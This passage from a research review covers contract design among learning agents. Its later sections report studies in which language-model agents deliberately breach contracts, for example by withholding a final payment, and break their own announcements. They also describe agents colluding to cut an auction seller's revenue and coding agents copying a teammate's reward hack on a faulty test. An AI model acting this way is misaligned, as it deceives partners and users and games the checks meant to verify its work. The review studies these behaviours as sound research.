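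The example game shows how much a hand-made contract space can help. If a contract can set only a fine for a lone defector, drawn at random between 0 and 3, two thirds of contracts make cooperation dominant. If it can set a separate payment of up to 3, in either direction, for each of the four outcomes, only 1.6% of random contracts make cooperation dominant for both agents, and about 5% make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If it can set only a signing payment, no contract works, because the payment doesn't change either agent's incentives.

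This makes Zhu and colleagues' explanation plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Their settings for DCL and mediated learning include a bonus for trying varied actions, which is large at first and shrinks during training. They list no such bonus for MOCA or for the agents without contracts, the two methods that settled on defection within a few rounds. MOCA may therefore have failed partly because its agents stopped exploring too soon. Running the same code with a fine for defection, with and without the bonus, would separate the two explanations.

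The two results are compatible if MOCA depends on its contract space. The original paper acknowledges that its researchers engineered the contracts by hand. In Harvest, for example, they had already identified the harmful act, and the environment could detect it. The agents only had to learn how to respond to a penalty for that act, choose its size and agree to it. So the experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to use a well-designed contract, but they don't show that agents can work out for themselves what the contract should cover.

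DCL needs no such list of harmful acts, but its designers decide that agreements cover the next action, or the next few, and that one refusal voids them. They also add a penalty for harmful proposals and a mechanism that carries out every agreement. This design works well in the prisoner's dilemma, where "cooperate" is a single action. In Cleanup, an action is a step to the left or a burst of cleaning, so an agreement on one action does little to settle who will do the cleaning. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* points out that contracts over joint actions can be laborious to write, because an agent has to know which contracts it would accept for every combination of actions in every state. Zhu and colleagues did not test DCL in Cleanup or Harvest.

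### Searching for the contract

A designer can also leave the choice of terms to a program. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a principal, a party outside the game that tries to maximise the group's reward. In their version of Cleanup, which has five harvesters, the principal chooses how many cleaners to recruit, up to five, and sets a tax on the harvesters' rewards that goes to the cleaners.

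The principal tests a contract by training a whole group of agents under it. This is slow and the results vary, so the principal uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from past tests and uses it to choose the next test expected to be most informative. The model predicts both the group's reward and the chance that every agent gets enough reward to take part. A cleaner must get at least 0, and a harvester at least as much as it would without the contract.

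Each search tested 20 contracts, using the first ten to start the model. The researchers repeated the search five times. The best contract recruited five cleaners with a tax of 4%. Each harvester then got 49.96, compared with 30.27 without cleaners. Part of that gain may come from having ten agents instead of five, because the comparison did not include five recruits working without a tax.

MOCA trains one set of policies for the whole contract space, while this method trains new agents for every contract it tests. No single policy has to handle many contracts, but the method used 20 full training runs to cover only two numbers. The designers again chose those numbers and also decided in advance which agents would harvest and which would clean.

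The agents never negotiate. The principal only checks after training whether each agent got enough, so it has no reason to give a cleaner much more than the minimum. Under the best contract, each cleaner got 0.28, while each harvester gained almost 20.

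## Contracts that shape or exploit a learner

An agent trained with DCL does not account for how its offers change what its partner learns. If an agent can predict its partner's learning, it can choose payments based on the habits they will create. Such payments can make cooperation possible, but they can also get the partner to work for nothing.

### Paying for the next learning step

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) presented a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Each agent learns an ordinary policy with parameters $\theta$ and a payment rule with parameters $\eta$. The payment rule takes the other agents' actions as input and sets how much to pay each of them.

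Suppose agent $i$ pays agent $j$. After an episode, the recipient makes an ordinary learning step,

$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)\; G^j_t(\eta^i),$$

where $\beta$ is its learning rate, $\pi^j$ its policy and $o^j_t$ its observation. $G^j_t$ is the discounted reward it collects from step $t$ onwards, including the payments. The agents then play another episode with the updated policies, and the giver adjusts its payment rule in the direction

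$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \left(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i,$$

where $J^i$ is the giver's own reward from the game in the new episode. The first factor measures how a change in the payment rule would have changed the recipient's new policy, and the second how that policy affects the giver. The giver also subtracts a cost for what it paid in the first episode.

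In the example game, let A pay B an amount $p$ whenever B cooperates, which B does with probability $y$. B's reward has slope $p - 1$ in $y$, so one exact learning step takes $y$ to $y + \beta(p-1)$. Each unit of $y$ is worth 2 to A, so A's benefit rises by $2\beta$ per unit of $p$. If A counts its payments in full, its cost rises by $y$ per unit of $p$. With a learning rate of 0.1, A therefore raises the payment only while B cooperates less than 20% of the time. A looks only one learning step ahead, so it misses the benefit of later steps. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both sides of this problem and suggest finding a way to stop the cost from driving payments to zero too early, and letting the giver look several steps ahead while it keeps the payment rule fixed.

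LIO still worked well in experiments. Two LIO agents came close to full cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a game called Escape Room, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Groups of two and three LIO agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 and 8. Agents that could give reward as an ordinary action did this well only in some runs. This is because a gift changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes, while standard reinforcement learning credits an action only with reward from the same episode. In a two-agent Cleanup, one agent cleaned while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as much as agents trained centrally on their joint reward.

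The payment rule in Cleanup became less accurate over time. For much of training, the harvester paid far more for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing, but after 40,000 episodes it also paid for misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that the harvester had "forgotten" the difference because its partner had stopped missing by then. A partner that was still learning could exploit this lapse.

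The outcome was less equal when only one agent used LIO. In the prisoner's dilemma, an LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. In the example game, a payment of just over 1 would be enough to get the learner to cooperate, and would leave it barely better off than without a contract.

The basic method requires access to the recipient's parameters and gradients. In a decentralised version, the giver estimates the recipient's policy from its actions, but must still know the recipient's observations and rewards and assume that the recipient uses reinforcement learning. This version also solved Escape Room, though more slowly. A recipient cannot refuse the giver's rewards in either version, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from using the rewards it gives to exploit others.

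### The free-fall contract

Exploiting a learner can take much less information than LIO uses. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal that pays a learner for each success but cannot see its effort. The principal needs to know only what each level of effort costs and achieves, and what kind of rule the learner follows. In the paper's main example, a success is worth 1 to the principal.

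| Effort | Cost to the learner | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| High | 1/2 | 1 |

Under a fixed contract, medium effort costs 1/6 and earns half the payment on average, so it is worthwhile only if the payment is at least 1/3. Moving from medium to high effort raises the cost by 1/3 and the chance of success by 1/2, so high effort requires a payment of at least 2/3. The principal gets $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$ per round with a payment of 1/3 and $1 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$ with a payment of 2/3, and no fixed contract gives it more.

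Now suppose there are 1,200 rounds. The principal pays just over 2/3 per success for the first 600 and nothing after that. The learner keeps a running total of what each level of effort would have earned so far, and chooses the level with the highest total.

| After round | No effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | just over 100 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

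During the first half, the learner chooses high effort and earns about 1/6 per round. When the payments stop, the total for high effort falls by 1/2 per round and the total for medium effort by only 1/6, so the learner switches to medium effort almost at once. It then works unpaid for 600 rounds, because the payments from the first half keep the total for medium effort above the total for no effort until the end. The principal gets $600 \times \tfrac13 + 600 \times \tfrac12 = 500$, or 5/12 per round, compared with 400 under the best fixed contract. The learner gains 100 in the first half and loses the same amount in the second.

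How much the changing contract harms the learner depends on which fixed payment it is compared with. The learner also ends with nothing under the fixed payment of 1/3, but it would have kept 200 under the fixed payment of 2/3. Welfare per round is 1/3 under the fixed payment of 1/3, 5/12 under the changing contract and 1/2 under the fixed payment of 2/3.

Many standard learning rules behave like this. Guruganesh and colleagues call a rule mean-based if it rarely takes an action whose total reward so far is well below the best action's. One example is multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of an action as its total grows. The researchers call a contract that pays a fixed rate and then nothing a free-fall contract, because the learner falls through lower and lower levels of effort. They prove that when a task can only succeed or fail, no other changing contract earns the principal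 more against mean-based learners in general. This is because paying the same amount earlier keeps the learner's past average high for longer, so the learner works harder for the same money.

These theorems concern learners that choose from a short list of actions and never forget. The gradient learner in the example game stores less, because its probability of cooperating cannot rise above one however long the good payments last. It would also keep working after payments stopped, but only until it unlearned the habit, and how long that takes depends on its learning rate, not on how long the payments had lasted.

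### Regret and swap regret

A learner's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all rounds and what the learner did earn. If $u_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the learner's choice, regret is

$$\max_a \sum_t \big[u_t(a) - u_t(a_t)\big].$$

A learner is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The learner above meets this standard because it earned 0, the same as the best single action in hindsight would have earned.

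Swap regret is a stricter measure. It allows a different replacement for each action that the learner took:

$$\max_{f} \sum_t \big[u_t(f(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big],$$

where $f$ assigns a replacement to every action. In the example, the learner could have kept its high-effort rounds and replaced all its medium effort with no effort. That would have saved it 100, so its swap regret is 1/12 per round, however many rounds there are.

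Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a party facing a learner with no swap regret cannot earn noticeably more than it would from the best fixed commitment. They group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action must be close to the best reply to the other party's average behaviour. If the other party is a principal offering contracts, it could have offered the group's average contract from the start and received the same reward, so no group can earn it noticeably more than the best fixed contract.

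Ordinary no-regret learning gives this protection to a learner with only two actions, as in the one-move example game, because the only possible swaps are the first action for the second, the second for the first, or both at once. With three actions, as in the effort example, mean-based learners can be exploited.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains how a learner with no swap regret avoids this kind of exploitation. When it switches to a new action, it collects fresh data on that action instead of relying on old totals. In the effort example, it would switch to medium effort when the payments stopped, find that medium effort now only loses reward, and soon stop working. The principal would earn about 200, half of what it would have earned from the best fixed contract.

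Hartline also shows that this protection can take a long time to take effect. In one game, the learner loses only a small amount $\varepsilon$ by taking the action that earns the other party 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a learner with an average regret of 0.005 could still be taking that action half the time. Hartline also notes that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions than no swap regret. Most contracts between learning agents have several stages, since the agents sign first and act later.

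A learner with no swap regret can also make it easier for the other player to find its best fixed commitment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) proves that in some games this takes exponentially many rounds against one mean-based learner, but far fewer against a learner with no swap regret.

### When the principal does not know the last round

The free-fall contract above depends on the principal stopping the payments at the right time. If the game continues past round 1,200 without payments, the learner stops working, and by round 1,500 the principal has lost its advantage over the best fixed contract. The principal could instead pay just over 1/3 from round 1,201 onwards and keep its lead of 100. That lead is 25% of what the fixed contract would have earned by round 1,200, but only 2.5% of what it would have earned by round 12,000. To extend the lead by the same method,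 the principal would first have to raise the learner's average past payment again, which is expensive.

Guruganesh and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any percentage advantage, there is a range of possible last rounds so wide that no principal can guarantee the advantage throughout it, even by choosing its payments at random. In the effort example, their proof rules out a guaranteed 10% advantage only when the latest possible last round is about 148 times the earliest, although a much narrower range may be enough. They also prove that whenever a changing contract can beat the best fixed one over a known number of rounds, the principal can still guarantee some small advantage over any finite range of possible last rounds.

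### When both sides gain

A changing contract can be better for the learner as well. Suppose there are four levels of effort, which cost 0, 0.03, 0.21 and 0.51 and succeed with probability 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The best fixed contract pays just over 0.1 per success. The learner then chooses the second level, which earns it almost nothing after the cost of effort, and the principal gets 0.27 per round.

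The best free-fall contract pays just over 0.75 for 80% of the rounds and nothing afterwards. The learner makes the highest effort while the payments last and then drops to the third level. It loses 0.21 per round at the end but averages 0.15 over the whole contract, while the principal averages 0.32. A learner with no swap regret would do worse here, because the principal could do no better than offer it the fixed contract.

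Guruganesh and colleagues show that such gains can be large. They construct problems with $n$ actions in which the changing contract multiplies welfare by a factor that grows linearly with $n$, and the learner's payoff by a factor that grows logarithmically. A mean-based learner fares worse as a buyer, and Hartline reports an earlier result in which the seller takes the buyer's entire surplus.

### Terms that protect a learner

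An agent negotiating a contract may not know whether its partner plans to change the payments later to benefit them both or to exploit it. The simplest protection is to fix the payments for the whole contract. Guruganesh and colleagues show that a no-regret learner under a fixed contract comes to choose the same actions as a fully rational agent, so even a mean-based learning rule is good enough.

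Parties that want to be able to revise the payments can limit how far they may fall. Suppose the contract in the 1,200-round example keeps the payment from ever dropping below 1/3. After the first half, the learner would make a medium effort and break even, so it would keep its 100. The principal would get 400, no more than under a fixed contract, so it would gain nothing by cutting the payment.

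A notice period helps only if the learner can act on the notice. A mean-based learner that is told at round 500 about a cut at round 601 will carry on, because the warning does not change its totals. But if it resets every total to zero when the new terms take effect, medium effort falls behind no effort within a few rounds and the unpaid work stops. Notice also gives the learner's owner time to arrange this reset or leave the contract.

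Resetting raises the bound on the learner's regret, which is a reason to limit the number of revisions. Hartline gives a bound for multiplicative weights when the learner sees what every action would have earned. With three actions and payoffs that vary by at most 1, total regret over 1,200 rounds is at most about 73. If the principal revises the terms every 100 rounds and the learner resets each time, the bound over the same 1,200 rounds rises to about 252. A principal that could revise the terms every few rounds would leave the learner no time to learn.

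The same care is needed when a contract is renewed. A principal could offer a generous contract, then a second one that pays nothing. The second would attract only a learner that judges it by what the learner earned under the first.

### Several candidates for one contract

Competition between agents gives a principal another way to shape their behaviour. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) studies a principal that learns which of several agents to hire in each round. The agents plan ahead, possibly with wrong beliefs about the environment, rather than learning by trial and error.

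The principal uses a monotone selection rule, so performing better in one round never makes an agent less likely to get work later. Effort therefore earns an agent a better chance of future payments as well as its current one. In the equilibria that Collina and colleagues consider, agents do not react to one another's past actions, and each works at least as hard as it would if guaranteed a contract for every round. The principal does about as well as if it had given the best agent that guarantee.

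If a contract pays an agent a share of the principal's gain, the agent would owe money when the gain is negative. Collina and colleagues solve this problem by having the principal keep a running balance with each agent and settle it at the end, forgiving any debt the agent still has.

Forgiving debts could make agents careless, but forgiveness is rare if the principal selects agents using a rule with no swap regret. An agent can end in debt only if hiring it lost the principal money overall. The principal would then have done better by hiring nobody in those rounds, and the rule keeps such losses small. A drawback of the tab for agents is that they receive nothing until the last round and must trust the principal to pay.

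### When both parties learn

Guruganesh and colleagues left open what happens when the principal is a learner too. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) come close to this case in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*. All the agents in their model are no-regret learners, but their owners choose the payment rules and keep them fixed long enough for the agents to settle. In two-player games, these payments leave neither side worse off than without them, but the gains can be very uneven. In their prisoner's dilemma, one agent defects and pays the other just enough to make it cooperate, as the LIO agent did.

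Payments between learning agents can also hurt outsiders, such as the seller in an auction. Suppose two agents bid repeatedly in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and one values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. Without payments between them, mean-based learners settle on a price of about 0.5. Kolumbus and colleagues find that the stronger bidder does best by paying the weaker one 0.25 for each bid of zero. The stronger bidder's average payoff then rises from 0.5 to about 0.56 and the weaker one's from 0 to about 0.25. This leaves the seller at most 0.19 per auction, down from about 0.5.

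In other recent theory, the principal learns while the agent simply gives its best response to each contract. Regret is how much less the principal earns than it would have with the best single contract. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that if the principal pays a fixed share of its reward, total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) let the principal set a separate payment for each of $m$ outcomes, and prove that worst-case regret then grows roughly as $T^{m/(m+1)}$. Ignoring constants, reducing this regret to an average of 0.01 per round takes a million rounds with two outcomes and a hundred million with three.

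Reinforcement learning can also train the principal directly. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) trains one this way in a Markov game, where the principal offers each agent a share of the reward. The agents accept or refuse each offer based on a fixed condition, so they do not need to learn what a contract is worth.

When both parties are learning, the principal has to try many contracts to find a good one, but the agent needs each contract to last long enough for it to adapt. If every contract runs for 600 rounds, testing a hundred of them takes 60,000 rounds. Shorter contracts would speed up the search, but the principal would then be judging each one by the behaviour of an agent that was still adjusting to it.

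## Whether agents keep their agreements, with and without enforcement

A principal that stops paying a learner under a free-fall contract is still following the contract. An agent can exploit its partner more directly by signing a contract and then not carrying it out. Automatic enforcement prevents this, so an enforced contract can fail only if the agents choose poor terms, refuse good ones or respond badly to them. Without enforcement, each agent also has to decide whether to do what it agreed to.

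### Enforced contracts and their rivals

Tewolde and colleagues compared enforced contracts with reputation, repetition and mediation. Six language models, each told to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas in every combination. Two of these were the example game and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the fourth, the trust game, one player chooses whether to invest and the other whether to share the return.

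The table shows payoffs on a scale where 0 is what the models would get if all defected and 1 is what they would get if all cooperated.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | New partners each round, with a record of their past and their partners' past | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, shorter record | New partners each round, with a record of their own past only | 0.32 | – |
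| Repetition | The same partner each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | A mediator with a published plan, which can move on an agent's behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Payments that depend on the agents' actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models proposed the contracts themselves and chose among them by approval voting. At least one proposal usually won every model's approval, and the models nearly always accepted the winning contract, although in theory they could have gotten stuck rejecting everything.

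In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% did. In the trust game, most models achieved this in only half to two thirds of their proposals. But the group could pick the best proposal, so it often needed only one model that could write a good contract.

Contracts scored 0.10 higher than mediation, but this is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the mediation result, so they did not clearly beat it. Part of the difference came from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to let a good mediator choose their move. The gains from contracts were uneven. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

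### Selection without learning

The last column of the table comes from replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which types that earn more than average become more common. In its simplest form, a type with share $p_k$ of the population and payoff $f_k$ has the share

$$p_k' = p_k\,\frac{f_k}{\bar f}$$

in the next step, where $\bar f$ is the average payoff. Suppose half of a population always cooperates in the example game and half always defects. Cooperators then average 1 and defectors 2, so the share of cooperators falls from a half to a third. With the fine of 1.5 for a lone defector, cooperators average 1.75 and defectors 1.25, so the share of cooperators rises to 58%.

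Tewolde and colleagues started the six models with equal shares of a population and ran 1,000 steps in which models that earned more gained share, as might happen if users switched to them. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative models died out and the average payoff fell to 0.02. Under contracts, the average payoff rose from 0.80 to about 1.

The procedure selects among six fixed models, so the result shows that those that earn the most under contracts are cooperative. A model trained on its own payoff could also discover behaviour that none of the six displayed, such as proposing a contract with a hidden loophole. After selection, repeating the game did almost as well as contracts, even though repetition enforces nothing. This suggests that much of repetition's lower score before selection came from models that played the repeated game badly.

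### Breaking deals in Diplomacy

Repetition works because an agent that breaks an agreement can lose later cooperation. Suppose that after each round of the example game another follows with probability $\delta$, and that A will never cooperate again once B defects. B expects a total of $2/(1-\delta)$ if it always cooperates. If it defects now, it gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when $\delta$ is at least one half. At the 80% that Tewolde and colleagues used, B expects 10 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. But if both agents know which round is the last, B loses no later cooperation by defecting in it. A can foresee this, so the threat also fails in the round before, and then in every earlier one.

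Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied broken deals in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's help to gain it. Their agents used neural networks trained on human play and by reinforcement learning. The researchers kept these networks fixed and added procedures for making deals about the next turn. Two players could agree to stay out of each other's territory, or agree on the exact moves both would make.

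When deals were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. The researchers then let some agents break their deals. A "conditional deviator" simulated the next turn for each of its possible moves, assuming that its partner would keep the deal, and picked the best move. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their deals.

One kind of agent responded to a breach by refusing to deal with the offender for the rest of the game. Another kind, the sanctioning agent, responded by choosing moves that maximised its own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's. When most of the agents were sanctioning agents, they won much more often than the agents that broke agreements.

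Finally, the researchers tuned a "learned deviator" against six sanctioning agents. It broke a deal only when the gain was large enough and the other players' power to retaliate was small enough, with both thresholds set by the tuning. It kept at least 99.7% of its deals and won only 1 to 2% more often than the sanctioning agents. With deals to stay out of each other's territory, the games in which it broke a deal lasted 101 turns on average, with the breach on turn 82. It won 53% of those games, while an average player wins one in seven. That win rate partly reflects its timing, since it waited until its rivals were weak, but an agent can still keep nearly all its agreements and break the one that decides the game.

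The sanctions also depend on agents continuing to punish when it hurts them. Kramár and colleagues found that sanctioning agents could gain by no longer punishing when it hurt them too much, so the honest population was close to an equilibrium but not at one. Only the deviator's two thresholds adapted, so the experiment did not show what would happen if all the agents kept learning.

### Announcements by language models

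Language models might pick up a habit of keeping promises from their training text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-move games. They assigned each player a public announcement, showed the model all the announcements and asked for its actual move. The models departed from their own announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and their reasoning usually didn't mention breaking a promise. But a model has less reason to honour an announcement that someone else made for it.

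A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by letting the models write their own announcements. Five agents each made a private plan, announced a move in turn, and then chose what to do. They repeated this for ten rounds and could see the results of earlier rounds.

How often agents broke their announcements depended more on the game than on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke them in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least, but did so 62% of the time when one player had to give up some reward for everyone's benefit. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99% across games. In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan.

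Breaking an announcement can be harmless. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, so each has a reason to order the expensive meal. The Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which earned each of them 2.99. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their word almost as often, but they announced cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones, which earned each of them 2.00.

How often some models broke their agreements changed over the rounds. In the diners' game, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, only 6% did in the second, and between 12% and 28% did in later rounds. In the game with one volunteer, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% to over 30%. Nobody updated the models' parameters, so these changes came from reading the history.

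When the researchers mixed models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting payoff differences lasted from the first round through the tenth. These agents had no shared definition of a promise, which Reed and colleagues' voting procedure would have given them. They also never agreed to anything, because no agent had to accept another's announcement or offer something in return.

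### A supply contract with no enforcement

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested full agreements in a simulation called ContractSim. A customer and a caterer negotiate in English over regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. They then play 11 weeks, alternating between weeks in which the customer pays and weeks in which the caterer buys ingredients and delivers. In the harder versions, prices vary, some ingredients spoil and some orders arrive incomplete. Only the caterer sees these problems, and nothing forces either side to keep the agreement.

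To measure breach, the researchers treat a contract as a constraint on the agents' joint behaviour. Let $\pi$ be a pair of policies, one for each agent, and let $C$ be 1 if everything that happened satisfied the contract and 0 otherwise. The pair complies if

$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid \pi) \geq 1 - \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ set to 0.05. The allowance matters because a caterer can plan carefully and still lose its tomatoes. This definition also covers incomplete contracts, since many pairs of policies may satisfy the same terms, and clauses that apply only after certain events, since $C$ depends on the whole history.

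The researchers then computed how a "conditional complier" would play. This agent earns as much as it can within the contract while its partner complies, and stops dealing once it sees a breach. It served both as a partner for the language models and as the standard for judging them.

Three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out 180 prepared contracts in each role. There were 4,860 games in total, including those against other partners and between the computed agents. Against conditional compliers, the models breached first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once it had received all the food. The table shows the results for caterers.

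| Caterer | Games in which it breached first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 40.7 |
| Conditional complier | 3% | 49.0 |

The gains from breaching were modest. As caterers, Claude and GPT earned about a tenth more than the complier, and as the customer, GPT earned 6% more. Gemini also breached but earned less.

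The models broke contracts about as often when an agent trying to comply could succeed 95% of the time as when it could succeed 55% of the time, so difficult terms do not explain the breaches. According to a preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' breaches were deliberate. In one case, a Claude caterer delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and then stopped. The deliberate breaches and this caterer's behaviour both fit a game with a known last week, in which an agent loses little by breaching near the end.

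The models were better at protecting themselves. When a partner broke the contract from the start, they stopped keeping their own side of it in at least 89% of games, though Claude lost almost 20 as a caterer before stopping.

Adding to the prompt an instruction not to breach first, or a statement that the models would deal with the same partner again, greatly reduced first breaches, to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. With both additions, customers' payoffs fell towards the complier's, and caterers' payoffs fell well below it. An owner who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out.

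The researchers supplied the contracts, so the test doesn't show whether models keep promises they negotiated themselves. Models might be more likely to keep such promises, though the self-written announcements in *When Agents Lie* give little reason to expect this.

### Agreeing to terms that can fail

In a separate test, the same models negotiated their own contracts and reached agreement in 159 of 162 cases. Of these contracts, 15% left at least one side worse off than no deal, and only 77% met the 95% standard for being possible to fulfil. In one of the two most unpredictable environments, the average contract benefited both sides for only three of the nine model pairings.

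Depending on the model, 11% to 31% of the proposals made as caterer were infeasible, compared with at most 3.5% of those made as customer. Models in both roles also passed over good offers and later accepted worse ones. A simple bargaining program, which started with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached, reached better contracts than the models did.

The models rarely wrote clauses to deal with problems, such as one that carried a missed delivery over to the next week or reduced the next payment. They included such clauses when prompted to, but the contracts became hardly more complete or easier to fulfil.

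*Empty Commitments* (2026) separates promises that an agent is already unable to keep when it makes them from promises that it later chooses to break. A penalty may make an agent more careful about what it promises, but it cannot help an agent that has misjudged its own abilities. A check before signing would help more. For example, the caterer's partner could ask to see how the planned deliveries would fare under bad luck.

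### What could enforce an agreement

Escrow would prevent the most common breach by GPT customers. The customer would pay the last instalment to a third party in advance, and the third party would release it on delivery. Delivery would be easy to check in ContractSim because both sides see what arrives. Where quality is hard to judge, the third party might release the money only when both sides agree. A customer who had put 10 in escrow could then refuse to agree until the caterer accepted 6.

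Escrow also holds back money that the work may need. In the simplest version of ContractSim, the smallest permitted weekly delivery costs \$8 in ingredients and the caterer starts with \$20, so it can pay for only two of the five deliveries itself. If the customer's whole payment stayed in escrow until the end, even an honest caterer would have to breach the contract.

Penalties need no money in advance, but they work only if the offender still has something to lose when they are applied. In CT-Bench, a player that could not make a promised payment scored zero, which is a strong deterrent but gives the partner nothing. An exit fee likewise protects the other side only if somebody can collect it. When the partner has to do the punishing itself, as in Diplomacy, it can lose more than it gains.

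Reputation extends the consequences of cheating beyond one partner, but in theory it still leaves room to cheat. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) analyses a seller that meets a new buyer in each round, and every buyer sees what happened in earlier rounds. The seller gains 1 from a sale and can then spend $\theta$ on high effort. If a buyer gains 1 from high effort and loses 1 from low effort, it will buy when it expects high effort with a probability of at least one half.

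Every seller in this model is tempted to cheat, but buyers don't know how strongly. Suppose $\theta$ is either 0.2 or 0.5. If buyers knew that it was 0.5, the most that such a seller could average would be 0.5. When they are unsure, a very patient seller can average

$$(1 - 0.5 \times 0.5)\times\frac{1-0.2}{1-0.5\times 0.2} \approx 0.67,$$

because buyers may take it for the seller with the lower cost. Pei shows how such a seller can build up trust with high effort, use it up with low effort and then rebuild it. If there are more than two possible costs, sellers with intermediate ones make a high effort in only about half of their sales in the long run. Equilibria in which nobody buys also remain.

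Language models made poor use of reputation in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record at all. A longer record, which should have helped them tell justified punishment from greed, lowered payoffs further. An agent with a bad record may also be able to start again under a new name. Wyse and colleagues point out that a stable reputation is harder to establish because people can create and shut down AI agents at will.

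A court or judge can decide cases that no program covers, but it has to interpret the agreement correctly and know who has authority over it. Under Singh's account of commitments, only the creditor, the party to whom a promise was made, may release the debtor from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested whether models follow this rule in group chats. Smaller models kept their promises even after the creditor had released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone in the chat told them to. Nearly all the models took a promise up again if a bystander said so. Giving the agent an explicit rule about who could release a promise and a ledger in which it recorded its commitments largely fixed these errors.

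### How cheating spreads

Most means of enforcement rely on other agents finding out about a breach, but that knowledge might also encourage them to copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied cheating among agents that write software. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and was told not to write code just to pass that test.

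In the first experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw them in the team's record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they did not. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted in 84 trials, and it reported the faulty test every time.

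These agents had fixed parameters and no contracts with one another, so the experiments test imitation. The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes from the old one. Also, a teammate's cheating showed the others how to pass a test that they could not pass honestly, whereas a customer can learn how to withhold a payment without an example. Still, the results are a reason for caution about public records of breaches, because a record that shows a breach going unpunished may do more harm than having no record.

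### Training language models under contracts

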